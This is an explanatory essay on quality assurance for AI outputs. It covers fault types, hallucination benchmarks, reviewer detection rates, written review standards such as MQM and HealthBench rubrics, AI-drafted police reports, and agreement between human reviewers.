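# Human review of AI outputs for errors, bias and hallucinations: what good quality assurance requires and who can judge it

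## What is human review of AI outputs, and what can be wrong with an output?

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept, correct or discard it. An output is anything the system makes for use, such as a text, a translation, a score for a job applicant, a recommended treatment or a piece of code. A lawyer who reads a brief drafted by a chatbot is reviewing, and so is a teacher who looks over machine-assigned marks. Some reviewers are domain experts, who have training and experience in the output's field. Others are generalists, careful readers without that training, such as editors, crowd workers or ordinary users.

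How much protection a reviewer gives depends on when they check outputs, how many they check, which faults they look for, and what they have available for comparison. The phrase "a human checks it" doesn't specify any of these details.

### When the review happens

Most people think of human review as a check of each output before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor reads a discharge letter that an AI system drafted, then signs it or changes it. Only this form of review can stop a particular error from reaching a particular patient. But the hospital learns little about quality from it, because a letter signed unchanged looks the same in the hospital's log whether it is sound or contains a mistake the doctor missed. Each additional letter also adds to the doctor's work.

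An audit checks a sample of outputs after they have been used. A translation agency might ask a senior translator to go slowly through fifty of last month's two thousand translations. If the agency picks the fifty at random, it gets an estimate of the error rate in real work, including the errors that an earlier reader let through. The audit comes too late for the customers who received the bad translations. It can also miss rare faults. If one translation in a hundred has a serious error, a random sample of fifty will include none of those translations about 60% of the time.

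An organisation can also grade a system before deploying it, by running it on test cases and having people mark the results. This helps it decide whether to use the system at all, and allows a fair comparison of two products on the same cases. The weakness is that test cases differ from real work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses this in its 2024 generative AI profile, which accompanies its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. A good score on an exam written for humans, such as a professional licensing exam, does not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the output, and real settings vary far more than test sets do. NIST suggests adding field testing, which simulates the conditions of actual use and observes what people do with the outputs. Even with field testing,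 a good grade does not guarantee that any particular later output will be sound.

### What can be wrong

NIST gives the example of an AI summary of a patient's records that contains false content and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Such a summary can go wrong in several ways, which differ in what a reviewer would need to notice them.

| Fault | Example in a summary of a patient's record | What exposes it |
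|---|---|---|
| False statement | Amoxicillin appears as a safe choice for a patient allergic to penicillin (it is a penicillin) | Medical knowledge or a reference work |
| Statement without support in the supplied source | "Stopped smoking in 2019", when the record has no entry on smoking | The record |
| Invented source | A reference to a treatment guideline that nobody ever published | A search for the guideline |
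| Omission | No mention of the blood thinner that the patient takes | The record |
| Faulty reasoning | "500 mg three times a day, 1,000 mg in total" | The page itself |
| Bias | Chest pain becomes "anxiety" more often for women than for men with the same findings | Many summaries side by side |

"Hallucination" is the everyday word for false statements, invented sources and statements unsupported by the source the user supplied, when an AI system presents them as fact. NIST prefers "confabulation", partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" treats a machine as though it had a mind. Its definition covers systems that "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content", and extends to output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. Omission fits the definition poorly, since an incomplete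 summary may contain nothing false, and NIST treats harmful bias as a separate risk. A reviewer told only to look for hallucinations is therefore checking for fewer problems than the table lists.

NIST attributes confabulation to the way generative models are designed. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, predicts the next word or word fragment from statistical patterns in its training data. This process produces both accurate and inaccurate sentences, so an inaccurate sentence may read just like an accurate one. NIST considers the problem particularly relevant to long answers to open-ended requests and to fields that require expertise or a lot of context.

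Some faults are visible on the page. Anyone who multiplies 500 by three will catch the wrong total in the table, and an attentive reader can catch a summary that contradicts itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, found such faults when it tested 18 AI models on simple tasks. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result step by step, then gave a different final answer. But plausible steps don't prove that an answer is right. NIST warns that systems also produce confabulated logic, in which plausible steps lead to a wrong answer, and that this can make people trust the answer more.

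To find the remaining faults, a reviewer must compare the output with something outside it. Readers notice a false statement only if they know better or look it up. Even an expert can miss an unsupported statement, because it may be plausible or even true. A physician, for example, has no reason to doubt that a patient stopped smoking in 2019 unless the physician opens the record. An invented citation looks like a real one, which is how such citations have ended up in court filings and consultants' reports. An omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, and newer models are not reliably better at avoiding omissions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on one of the tests behind the firm's coding index because it more often left out key facts.

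Bias may not be present in any single output. According to NIST, when users asked image generators for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges, the systems showed too few women and members of racial minorities. A reviewer approving such pictures one at a time would have no reason to reject a picture of a male judge, even if a hundred pictures together included hardly any women. NIST also counts uneven performance as bias. A system may work less well in some languages or dialects, and a reviewer who sees only standard English won't discover this.

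To find most of these faults, the reviewer has to compare the output with its source, a reference work or the other outputs, because reading it more carefully does not help much.

An output's tone is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge (a model that grades the output of other models) label the wrong answers in their test. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so it is unclear whether hedging signals error, even for Anthropic's models. Many of the errors were also small, which makes a wrong answer read much like a right one. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, though a second AI judge put that share at 32%.

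Faults also differ in severity. A material error, such as the missing blood thinner, is one that would change a decision or harm someone if nobody corrected it. A misspelt street name usually isn't material.

### How often current models still fail

Results from autumn 2026 suggest that checking AI outputs is still worth the cost, despite the rapid improvement in AI systems, although none of the results measures ordinary office work directly.

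Artificial Analysis puts 3,000 factual questions to each model, in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. The model gets one try at each question and has no search tool. When the firm launched the test, called AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that grading with no penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. The firm therefore publishes a "hallucination rate" alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

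hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the maximum effort setting. Google's models had far lower rates in late October, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article on Carbon's release.

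A hallucination rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. The share of all its answers that are false is therefore lower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the test's hard questions wrongly, or roughly one in eight. Those 12 percentage points, out of the 21 it did not get right, give a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. A low rate does not indicate wide knowledge. The third-lowest belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

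The distinction matters a good deal to a reviewer because, when two systems have equally little information about a question, a gap left by one is easier to notice than a plausible answer made up by the other.

The rate also varies widely between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. The September and November figures are not strictly comparable because, in between, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones, as Artificial Analysis (2026) described in October. Settings also affect the rate, which is 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. An organisation that planned its checking around one model's record cannot assume that the plan suits the next release. Because the test forbids search, the rates may also be quite different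 for a system that can consult documents.

Humanity's First Exam, the test by Kelly and colleagues, measures how consistently models handle tasks that people find easy. One task asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four, an original and three close variants, and the researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. The average for the same five models dropped to 85.8%.

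| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts that it failed only some of the time. Running each test case once before deployment will therefore expose the constant failures but miss many of the intermittent ones. A model's result on one prompt is also weak evidence of how it will do on a nearly identical one. The prompts came in families of four near-identical versions, and for the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, with the other three solved on every run.

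The test exaggerates the problem for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and about 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. On text-only families, the nine best models got all sixteen right 83% to 97% of the time. A single person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time on the original prompts kept in the final test. Models did best on mathematics and rule-following and worst on vision, and for people the order was reversed. This seems to me the more hopeful finding for human review, because a reviewer can catch a machine's errors without being more accurate overall, provided the two do not make the same mistakes.

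### Counting what a reviewer catches

Three rates describe how well a review works. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer marks as faulty. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer marks as faulty. The residual error rate is the share of all outputs that still contain an error after the review.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are faulty. The reviewer has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. (These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic; experiments have measured real ones.)

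| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 30 errors and misses 20. If someone then corrects the 30 properly and does not damage the 95 sound outputs that were wrongly flagged, the error rate is 2%, down from 5% without review. However, only 30 of the 125 flags, or 24%, are correct.

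The detection rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error but is no use. The share of outputs that are faulty matters as well. If the same reviewer checks a better AI system, with 10 faulty outputs in 1,000, the reviewer will catch 6, miss 4 and raise 99 false alarms. Only about one flag in eighteen is now right, though the reviewer is as skilled as before, and might understandably begin to flag less.

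An organisation that only checks outputs before use sees the 125 flags but never learns about the 20 errors among the 875 outputs that passed. To work out its detection rate, it needs an audit or some other independent check of the passed outputs.

The same person's detection rate can vary. It can fall because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when other available information contradicts it. NIST calls this "excessive deference" to automated systems and warns that it can worsen the risks from both confabulation and bias.

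## Why do reviewers need a written standard of correct output?

A detection rate is meaningful only after someone has decided which outputs are faulty. In many offices the reviewer decides this alone, guided by an instruction such as "check this for accuracy". A standard of correct output is a written statement of what an output must contain, must not contain and must agree with to pass.

Without a written standard, the easiest test for reviewers to apply is whether the text reads well and sounds plausible, and faulty AI outputs often pass it. In 2024 Kasner and Dušek had several small open models write up structured data such as weather forecasts and ice hockey statistics. The texts were generally fluent, but 76% to 86% of them contained at least one factual or semantic error, as Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) recount in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain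 Training Data*. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to current systems.

Police officers now face this problem daily, because hundreds of US departments use AI to draft incident reports. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast episode, the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn describes the temptation for officers to think an AI draft is better than their own because its grammar is better. The criminologist Ian Adams, a former officer, says he has never seen an officer get into trouble in cross-examination over a misspelt word. Wrong or missing facts often cause trouble in cross-examination.

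Without a written standard, two reviewers may also apply different tests. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows why judging translations is hard with the example of one translation that sounds more natural than another but is slightly inaccurate. Which one is better depends on what the translation is for. A reviewer of advertising copy and a reviewer of dosage instructions should choose differently, and if no standard tells them how to choose, each will use their own judgment.

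The third problem is that without a written standard, a firm may not be able to work out why an error got through review. Say three employees each approve a hundred AI-drafted letters to customers. One compares every figure with the customer's account, another reads for tone, and the third mainly checks the names. The firm's records show 300 approvals. When a customer complains about a wrong figure, the firm cannot tell whether the reviewer checked the figures and missed the error or never checked them. A reviewer who did check may need more time or training, but if the reviewer didn't, the firm needs to change the instruction.

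### The parts of a usable standard

A standard should first name what the reviewer must compare the output with. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a case that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Axon's Draft One tool transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts a report from it. One draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage the woman said that there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the tool on a past case, and a reviewer could not have found it from the draft alone.

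The reference should be as close to the event as possible. Police tools process the recording in several stages before a language model writes anything, and Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI International, points out that each stage can go wrong. An officer who compares the draft with the automatic transcript will miss any transcription errors.

A list of required content makes omissions easier to notice. Long before AI drafting, Quinn wrote such a list for stolen-car reports, at least one in ten of which he estimated were false. Patrol officers had to record whether the owner could account for the keys, had recently been in an accident, was behind on payments or had just changed insurance. Without the list, a supervisor would have no reason to question a smoothly written report that didn't mention insurance.

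The standard also needs to list forbidden content, because an output can include everything required and still add something harmful. For a police report, the list might include statements that neither the footage nor the officer supports, guesses about motive, and bystanders' personal details.

Error categories let an organisation count faults and trace their causes. They may also change what reviewers notice. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) categorises errors in AI answers to questions about scientific papers. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience judged answers about their own papers. From 68 question-and-answer pairs, the team derived 20 error patterns in seven categories, including made-up citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine several documents correctly. The researchers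 then watched ten other scientists do the same task. These scientists found errors of correctness and completeness unprompted, and the list of categories seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle hallucinations and citation errors. The study was small and qualitative, and some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time.

An example from the same study shows why precise error categories are useful. An AI system described how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it to use. The expert judged the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main initial test, which had produced most of the lessons about improving the array. The expert recorded an incomplete answer and a chronological error. A model developer reviewing the same answer recorded that it lacked detail and crucial information. Those notes would have been much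 less useful to the person repairing the system.

Severity levels separate serious errors from minor ones. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for translation reviewers, defines severity by how much an error affects the text's usability. But the labels need examples. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that some professional translators marked errors much more harshly than others, even though they all regularly used the same scheme. After inspecting the data, the researchers suspected that the translators often disagreed about whether an error was minor or major. They recommend clear guidelines and training, and they advise giving all the competing translations of a document to the same reviewer, so that the reviewer's harshness affects every system equally.

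The standard then needs a pass mark and a rule for claims that nobody can check. Suppose a draft police report states that a suspect "is known to carry a knife", and neither the footage nor the officer's memory confirms it. Without a rule, the reviewer has to guess whether to pass or reject the sentence. A workable rule might require the reviewer to search the department's records and delete the sentence if they contain nothing to support it. Other fields need their own rules. For legal citations, the standard needs to specify whether the reviewer must only confirm that the case exists or must also read it.

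### Scoring a translation with MQM

Translators have one of the most developed standards, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. The reviewer highlights each error in the text and gives it a category and a severity, and software calculates a score from these marks. Each organisation can add or remove categories to suit its work.

Freitag and colleagues at Google adapted MQM to compare translation systems. Their main error categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale conventions such as date formats. A major error may confuse or mislead readers because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error would not mislead readers, but they would notice it or find the text less clear or appealing. Reviewers can use a neutral mark to record a personal preference without lowering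 the score.

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to identify separate errors ("non-translation") | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

A punctuation mistake that changes the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error. Reviewers mark at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence), so the worst possible score for a segment is 25.

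Here is an invented passage from a German medicine leaflet, with an English translation and one reviewer's marks.

| German source | Translation | Errors | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nehmen Sie zweimal täglich eine Tablette nach dem Essen. | Take one tablet twice daily before meals. | "nach" means "after": mistranslation, major | 5 |
| Nicht anwenden, wenn Sie schwanger sind oder stillen. | Do not use if you are pregnant. | "or breastfeeding" is missing: omission, major | 5 |
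| Unter 25 °C lagern und vor Licht schützen. | Store below 25 °C and guard against the light | Awkward wording, minor; no full stop, minor punctuation | 1.1 |

The three segments have 11.1 penalty points in total, an average of 3.7 per segment, where zero is perfect. If several reviewers mark the same passage, its score is the average of their scores.

An omission leaves no words to highlight in the translation, so reviewers need somewhere else to mark it. Freitag and colleagues had reviewers highlight the missing words in the source text. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) instructs reviewers to click a marker labelled "missing".

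To set a pass mark, an organisation needs a score that doesn't depend on the length of the text. *LQM* (2026), which extends MQM with more linguistic detail, uses this formula, with zero as the lowest possible result:

quality score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

Suppose the three sentences come from a 300-word leaflet with no other errors. The leaflet scores 100 × (1 − 11.1/300), or 96.3. It would pass the threshold of 95 that *XToM* (2025) applied to translated test questions, even though it fails to warn breastfeeding women and gives everyone the wrong instruction about meals.

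Many versions of MQM therefore include a "critical" severity above major. The default penalties in the MQM tutorial *Preliminary Stage* are 0, 1, 5 and 25 points for the four levels. If the reviewer marks the missing warning as critical, the leaflet has 31.1 penalty points and its score falls to 89.6. Whether this is a pass depends on the pass rule. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of AI translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, tried two rules. The score-only rule counted 95 or more as a high pass, 87 to 94 as a low pass and anything lower as a fail. The stricter rule also failed any translation with a critical error. Six translations were low passes under the score-only rule but failed under the stricter one, as the leaflet would.

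The weights affect the score as much as the reviewer's marks do. Earlier MQM guidance recommended 10 points for a major error and 100 for a critical one. With those penalties, and a full point for each of the two minor errors, the same leaflet scores about 63.

Anyone who borrows published weights should therefore know why they were chosen. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart, not because it estimated harm to readers. They also left out the critical level, because its definition depends on the context and they were judging news translations for no particular reader. A pharmacy knows its readers, so it can define a critical error as one that could lead someone to take the medicine wrongly or to take it when they should not. By that definition, the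 mistake about meals may also be critical, depending on the drug, so the pharmacy should settle this with an example in its guidelines.

### Scoring a health answer with HealthBench

MQM works because a translation has a source text to compare it with. An answer to a patient's question has none. Arora and colleagues (2025), in *HealthBench*, a test published by OpenAI, dealt with this by having physicians write out what a good answer to each question would include. The result is a rubric, a standard broken into separate criteria, each marked as met or not met and often weighted. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians produced 48,562 criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points each. Positive points reward things that the answer should contain, and negative points penalise things that it should not. An AI judge marks each criterion, and the score for the answer is:

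score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

In this invented example, a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks whether to give her fever medicine. The longer of two answers tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently, lists danger signs, asks how she is feeding, and then states a dose. The shorter answer is one sentence telling the parent to have a doctor see the baby now.

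| Criterion | Points | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby urgently | +10 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Advises against fever medicine unless a clinician recommends it | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Asks how the baby is feeding | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Gives a dose of fever medicine | −8 | Met | Not met |
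| Score | | 12/25 = 48% | 10/25 = 40% |

The longer answer earns 20 of the 25 positive points and loses 8 for the dose, but it still beats the shorter answer, which contains nothing dangerous. This may not matter much when a developer averages thousands of such scores to compare two models. But a clinic deciding whether to send a particular answer needs the kind of rule the Galen study used, such as failing any answer that meets a criterion worth −8 or worse.

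HealthBench's criteria are good at exposing omissions because a physician decided in advance what each answer should include. But nobody has written criteria for new questions from patients. A clinic could write criteria for common types of question, such as those about fever in a baby under three months, and have a clinician review answers to the rest without a rubric. Even with a rubric, physicians will sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

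### How standards fail

People who write a standard often discover what they want only after seeing the AI system's outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift". They had nine industry practitioners grade AI outputs with a tool that helped turn their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret existing ones. This makes early and late grades hard to compare, since an output that passed at first might fail later.

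Even experienced users of a mature scheme change its categories after trying it out. Freitag and colleagues started with MQM and a pool of professional translators, but they added the "non-translation" category only after a pilot run.

Drift is not inevitable, though. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, used rubrics fixed before the participating scientists saw any AI-written paper. The scientists later judged whether each paper had followed the research direction set for it. An automated process applying the rubrics agreed with the scientists on all 41 judgements. The likely reason is that the question was narrow. People can more easily say in advance what counts as following a given direction than what makes a summary "useful" or a letter "appropriate".

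Organisations can plan for drift by trying out a draft standard on a few dozen real outputs before relying on it. If they change it later, they should date the new version and regrade a sample of old outputs, or an apparent improvement in quality may only reflect a more lenient standard. As a further safeguard, annotators for *ReportLogic* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, check the AI-generated rubrics that guide them before using them. They confirm that each rubric's question addresses the right thing and that its examples match the question, and they send back faulty rubrics for replacement.

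A stable standard can also omit the kind of failure that the tool produces. Draft One works from the words on an audio recording, so it has no access to what the officer saw. If a man was sweating and kept looking at the door while he said that everything was fine, the draft will include only what he said, unless the officer adds the rest. Quinn thinks such observations are often more valuable than the words, especially when someone is lying.

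Adams and colleagues (2026) tested whether supervisors catch this gap. They recruited 92 police supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, and collected 354 evaluations of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial. Officers had drafted 20 of the 80 with Draft One, according to an article by the ACLU, a US civil liberties group that opposes such tools. The supervisors did not know which ones when they rated each report on qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy, and decided whether to approve it.

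The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. They also rated them as less complete. Yet they approved about 22% of the reports in each group. When the researchers asked which reports involved AI, the supervisors did no better than chance.

The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by polished AI prose. Adams and colleagues conclude from the approvals that supervisors noticed something was missing but, given their idea of an acceptable report, did not consider it important enough to change their decision. This conclusion matters more for quality assurance because reports go to the prosecutor on the basis of the approvals. The evidence is limited because the accuracy ratings were impressions, the difference in them was only modestly significant (p = 0.038), and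 with 20 AI-assisted reports the study could easily have missed a small difference in approval rates.

The supervisors' criteria probably lack a requirement to include what the officer saw because they date from a time when the author of a report had always been at the scene. An organisation that reuses a checklist for human work should find out what information the AI system never receives and add it to the required content. For these reports, the new item might read: "The officer has added what they saw, including how each person behaved, or has stated that there is nothing to add."

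### Do rubrics reward box-ticking?

Critics of rubrics argue that an output can meet every criterion and still be poor, and *Into the Unknown* provides evidence for this. Its rubrics matched the scientists on all 41 narrow judgements, but on overall quality and impact the rubric verdicts agreed with the scientists' only about 69% of the time, with a wide margin of uncertainty. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story or guide readers through its findings, and the makers of the test concede that no rubric item could capture that well. A related worry is that people and AI developers will tailor outputs to the criteria. If a rubric gives points for mentioning danger signs, an answer that lists thirty of them will earn the points but be of little use to a frightened parent.

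The objection is valid against treating a rubric as a complete description of quality. A rubric can list necessary conditions, so failing one is a good reason to reject an output, but meeting them all shows only that the output has none of the listed faults. If readability or persuasiveness matters, the reviewer can finish the list and then answer one more question, "Would you send this under your own name?", and give a reason. Reasons that recur can be considered as new criteria.

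Dropping the rubric in favour of an overall impression would not solve the problem either. The police supervisors' approvals were overall judgements, and they did not reflect the incompleteness that the same supervisors had recorded separately. In translation, *Error Span Annotation* found that overall scores grouped many systems together, while MQM distinguished between them better. However, when Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professional translators rate sentences from 0 to 6, the ranking of systems was almost the same as under MQM. These translators still had a written standard, though a much shorter one, because the scale described what four of its levels meant. A short scale used by experts may be enough for an organisation that only wants to know which of two products is better. But to correct an output, the reviewer also needs to know where the error is, which an overall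 score does not show.

### "Check for accuracy", rewritten

Many offices now use AI to summarise their meetings, and a typical instruction to the person who sends out the summary is "Check for accuracy before sending." A more concrete instruction could look like this.

| Part of the standard | Instruction to the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Reference | Compare the summary with the recording. Use the automatic transcript only to find the right passage. |
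| Required content | Every decision, with any condition attached to it. Every task, with the person responsible and the deadline, if anyone stated one. Every question left open. |
| Information missing from the recording | Ask the chair about votes by show of hands, figures on slides and anything agreed after the recording stopped. |
| Forbidden content | Decisions that nobody made, deadlines that nobody stated, and anything that a participant asked to keep out of the minutes. |
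| Error categories | Contradicts the recording; has no support in the recording; omission; wrong person; wording. |
| Severity | An error is material if a reader could do the wrong thing because of it, or believe that an open question is settled. All other errors are minor. |
| Pass mark | Send the summary when no material error remains. If the draft had three or more, discard it and write a new one from the recording. |
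| Claims that the recording does not settle | Ask the speaker. If there is no answer by the end of the day, delete the claim or mark it "unconfirmed". |

Suppose the draft reads: "The team agreed to launch on 12 May. Priya will send the revised budget by Friday." A reviewer who attended the meeting and remembers talk of May and a budget would probably find this accurate. A reviewer using the written standard finds the two passages in the recording and listens to them. The team agreed to 12 May provided that the legal department had no objection, so the summary omits a condition. Priya promised the budget "once finance gets back to me", and nobody mentioned Friday. Both errors are material, because a colleague could book advertising for a launch that the lawyers have yet to clear, and another could plan a Monday meeting around a budget that might not be ready. The reviewer corrects both sentences,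 then asks the chair what the recording could not have picked up. The chair says the team also voted, by show of hands, to drop one of the two products.

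## How far do qualified reviewers agree with one another?

How often reviewers disagree shows the minimum rate at which they make mistakes, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two people check the same meeting summary against the recording, using the same written standard, and only one passes it, then one of them is wrong, assuming there is a correct verdict. Two reviewers who give opposite verdicts on 30% of outputs are therefore wrong at least 15% of the time on average, because each disagreement contains one mistake in two verdicts. The true figure may be higher, since they can also make the same mistake. When competent reviewers often disagree, a "pass" from one of them is weak evidence that an output is correct.

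### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of outputs on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. For example, if each reviewer flags 10 of 100 outputs but they flag only 2 of the same ones, they still agree on 84% of the outputs, mostly because neither flagged 82 of them.

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Reviewer A passes | 8 | 82 | 90 |
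| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 84 outputs (2 + 82), which sounds good. But two people who each flagged ten outputs at random would do almost as well. Both would flag the same output 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Kappa measures how far reviewers get beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

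A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. Researchers often call 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and anything above that "substantial", though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Kappa also depends on how common flags are. If each reviewer had flagged 50 outputs, 42 of them the same, they would still have agreed on 84 outputs, but kappa would be 0.68. Statisticians disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* discusses Gwet's method, a newer one that has become popular. For the reviewers in the table, it gives about 0.80 instead of 0.11. Because the two results differ so much, it helps to have a measure such as F1, which compares the flags directly. F1 is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total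 number of flags both reviewers raised. Here it is 4/20, or 0.20, so these reviewers are mostly either finding different errors or flagging errors that aren't there.

### Agreement among professionals

In *GDPval*, a test published by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation. The graded set contained 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Graders received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the others by AI systems. They then ranked the pieces, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI system, because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself.

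Agreement between graders was 71%, on a measure that gives partial credit when only one of them calls a tie. A verdict scores 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so "tie" and "AI wins" count as half an agreement. Graders who picked a winner by tossing a coin would score 50%, and those who chose at random among all three verdicts would score 56%. So 71% is better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's, so graders may well agree less about the work of today's much stronger models.

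Physicians had a narrower job in HealthBench, where they decided whether an answer to a health question met a written criterion. Their agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. By a simple count, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. If every case had a right answer, at least 11% of their decisions were wrong. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, which would produce about 65% agreement by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

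The two researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the physicians' marks came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| The particular case, and everything else | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few were consistently harsh or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. An organisation in the same position would gain little from looking for a single bad reviewer.

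Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in judgement, which seems too strong because part of it reflects ordinary differences in whether answers meet a criterion. Their separate analysis of disagreement is more informative. The criterion being applied explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The physicians' specialty, as far as the researchers could infer it, made no detectable difference.

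Agreement can be higher when reviewers compare a text with a source. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently check AI summaries of 46 medical documents. The clinicians' agreement on which important sentences a summary had left out, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for summaries of doctor-patient conversations. They agreed less on which sentences were hallucinated, but such sentences were rare, so a few different decisions could change the result a lot.

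### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose an AI-drafted letter to a patient doesn't mention that the hospital doubled the dose of a blood pressure tablet. One reviewer flags the omission and another passes the letter. The second reviewer may have skimmed the record and missed the change. They may have seen it but thought the instruction "list all new medicines" didn't cover a new dose of an old one. Or they may think the letter should be short and the dose belongs on the pharmacy's separate list. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so the hospital needs to ask both reviewers for their reasons.

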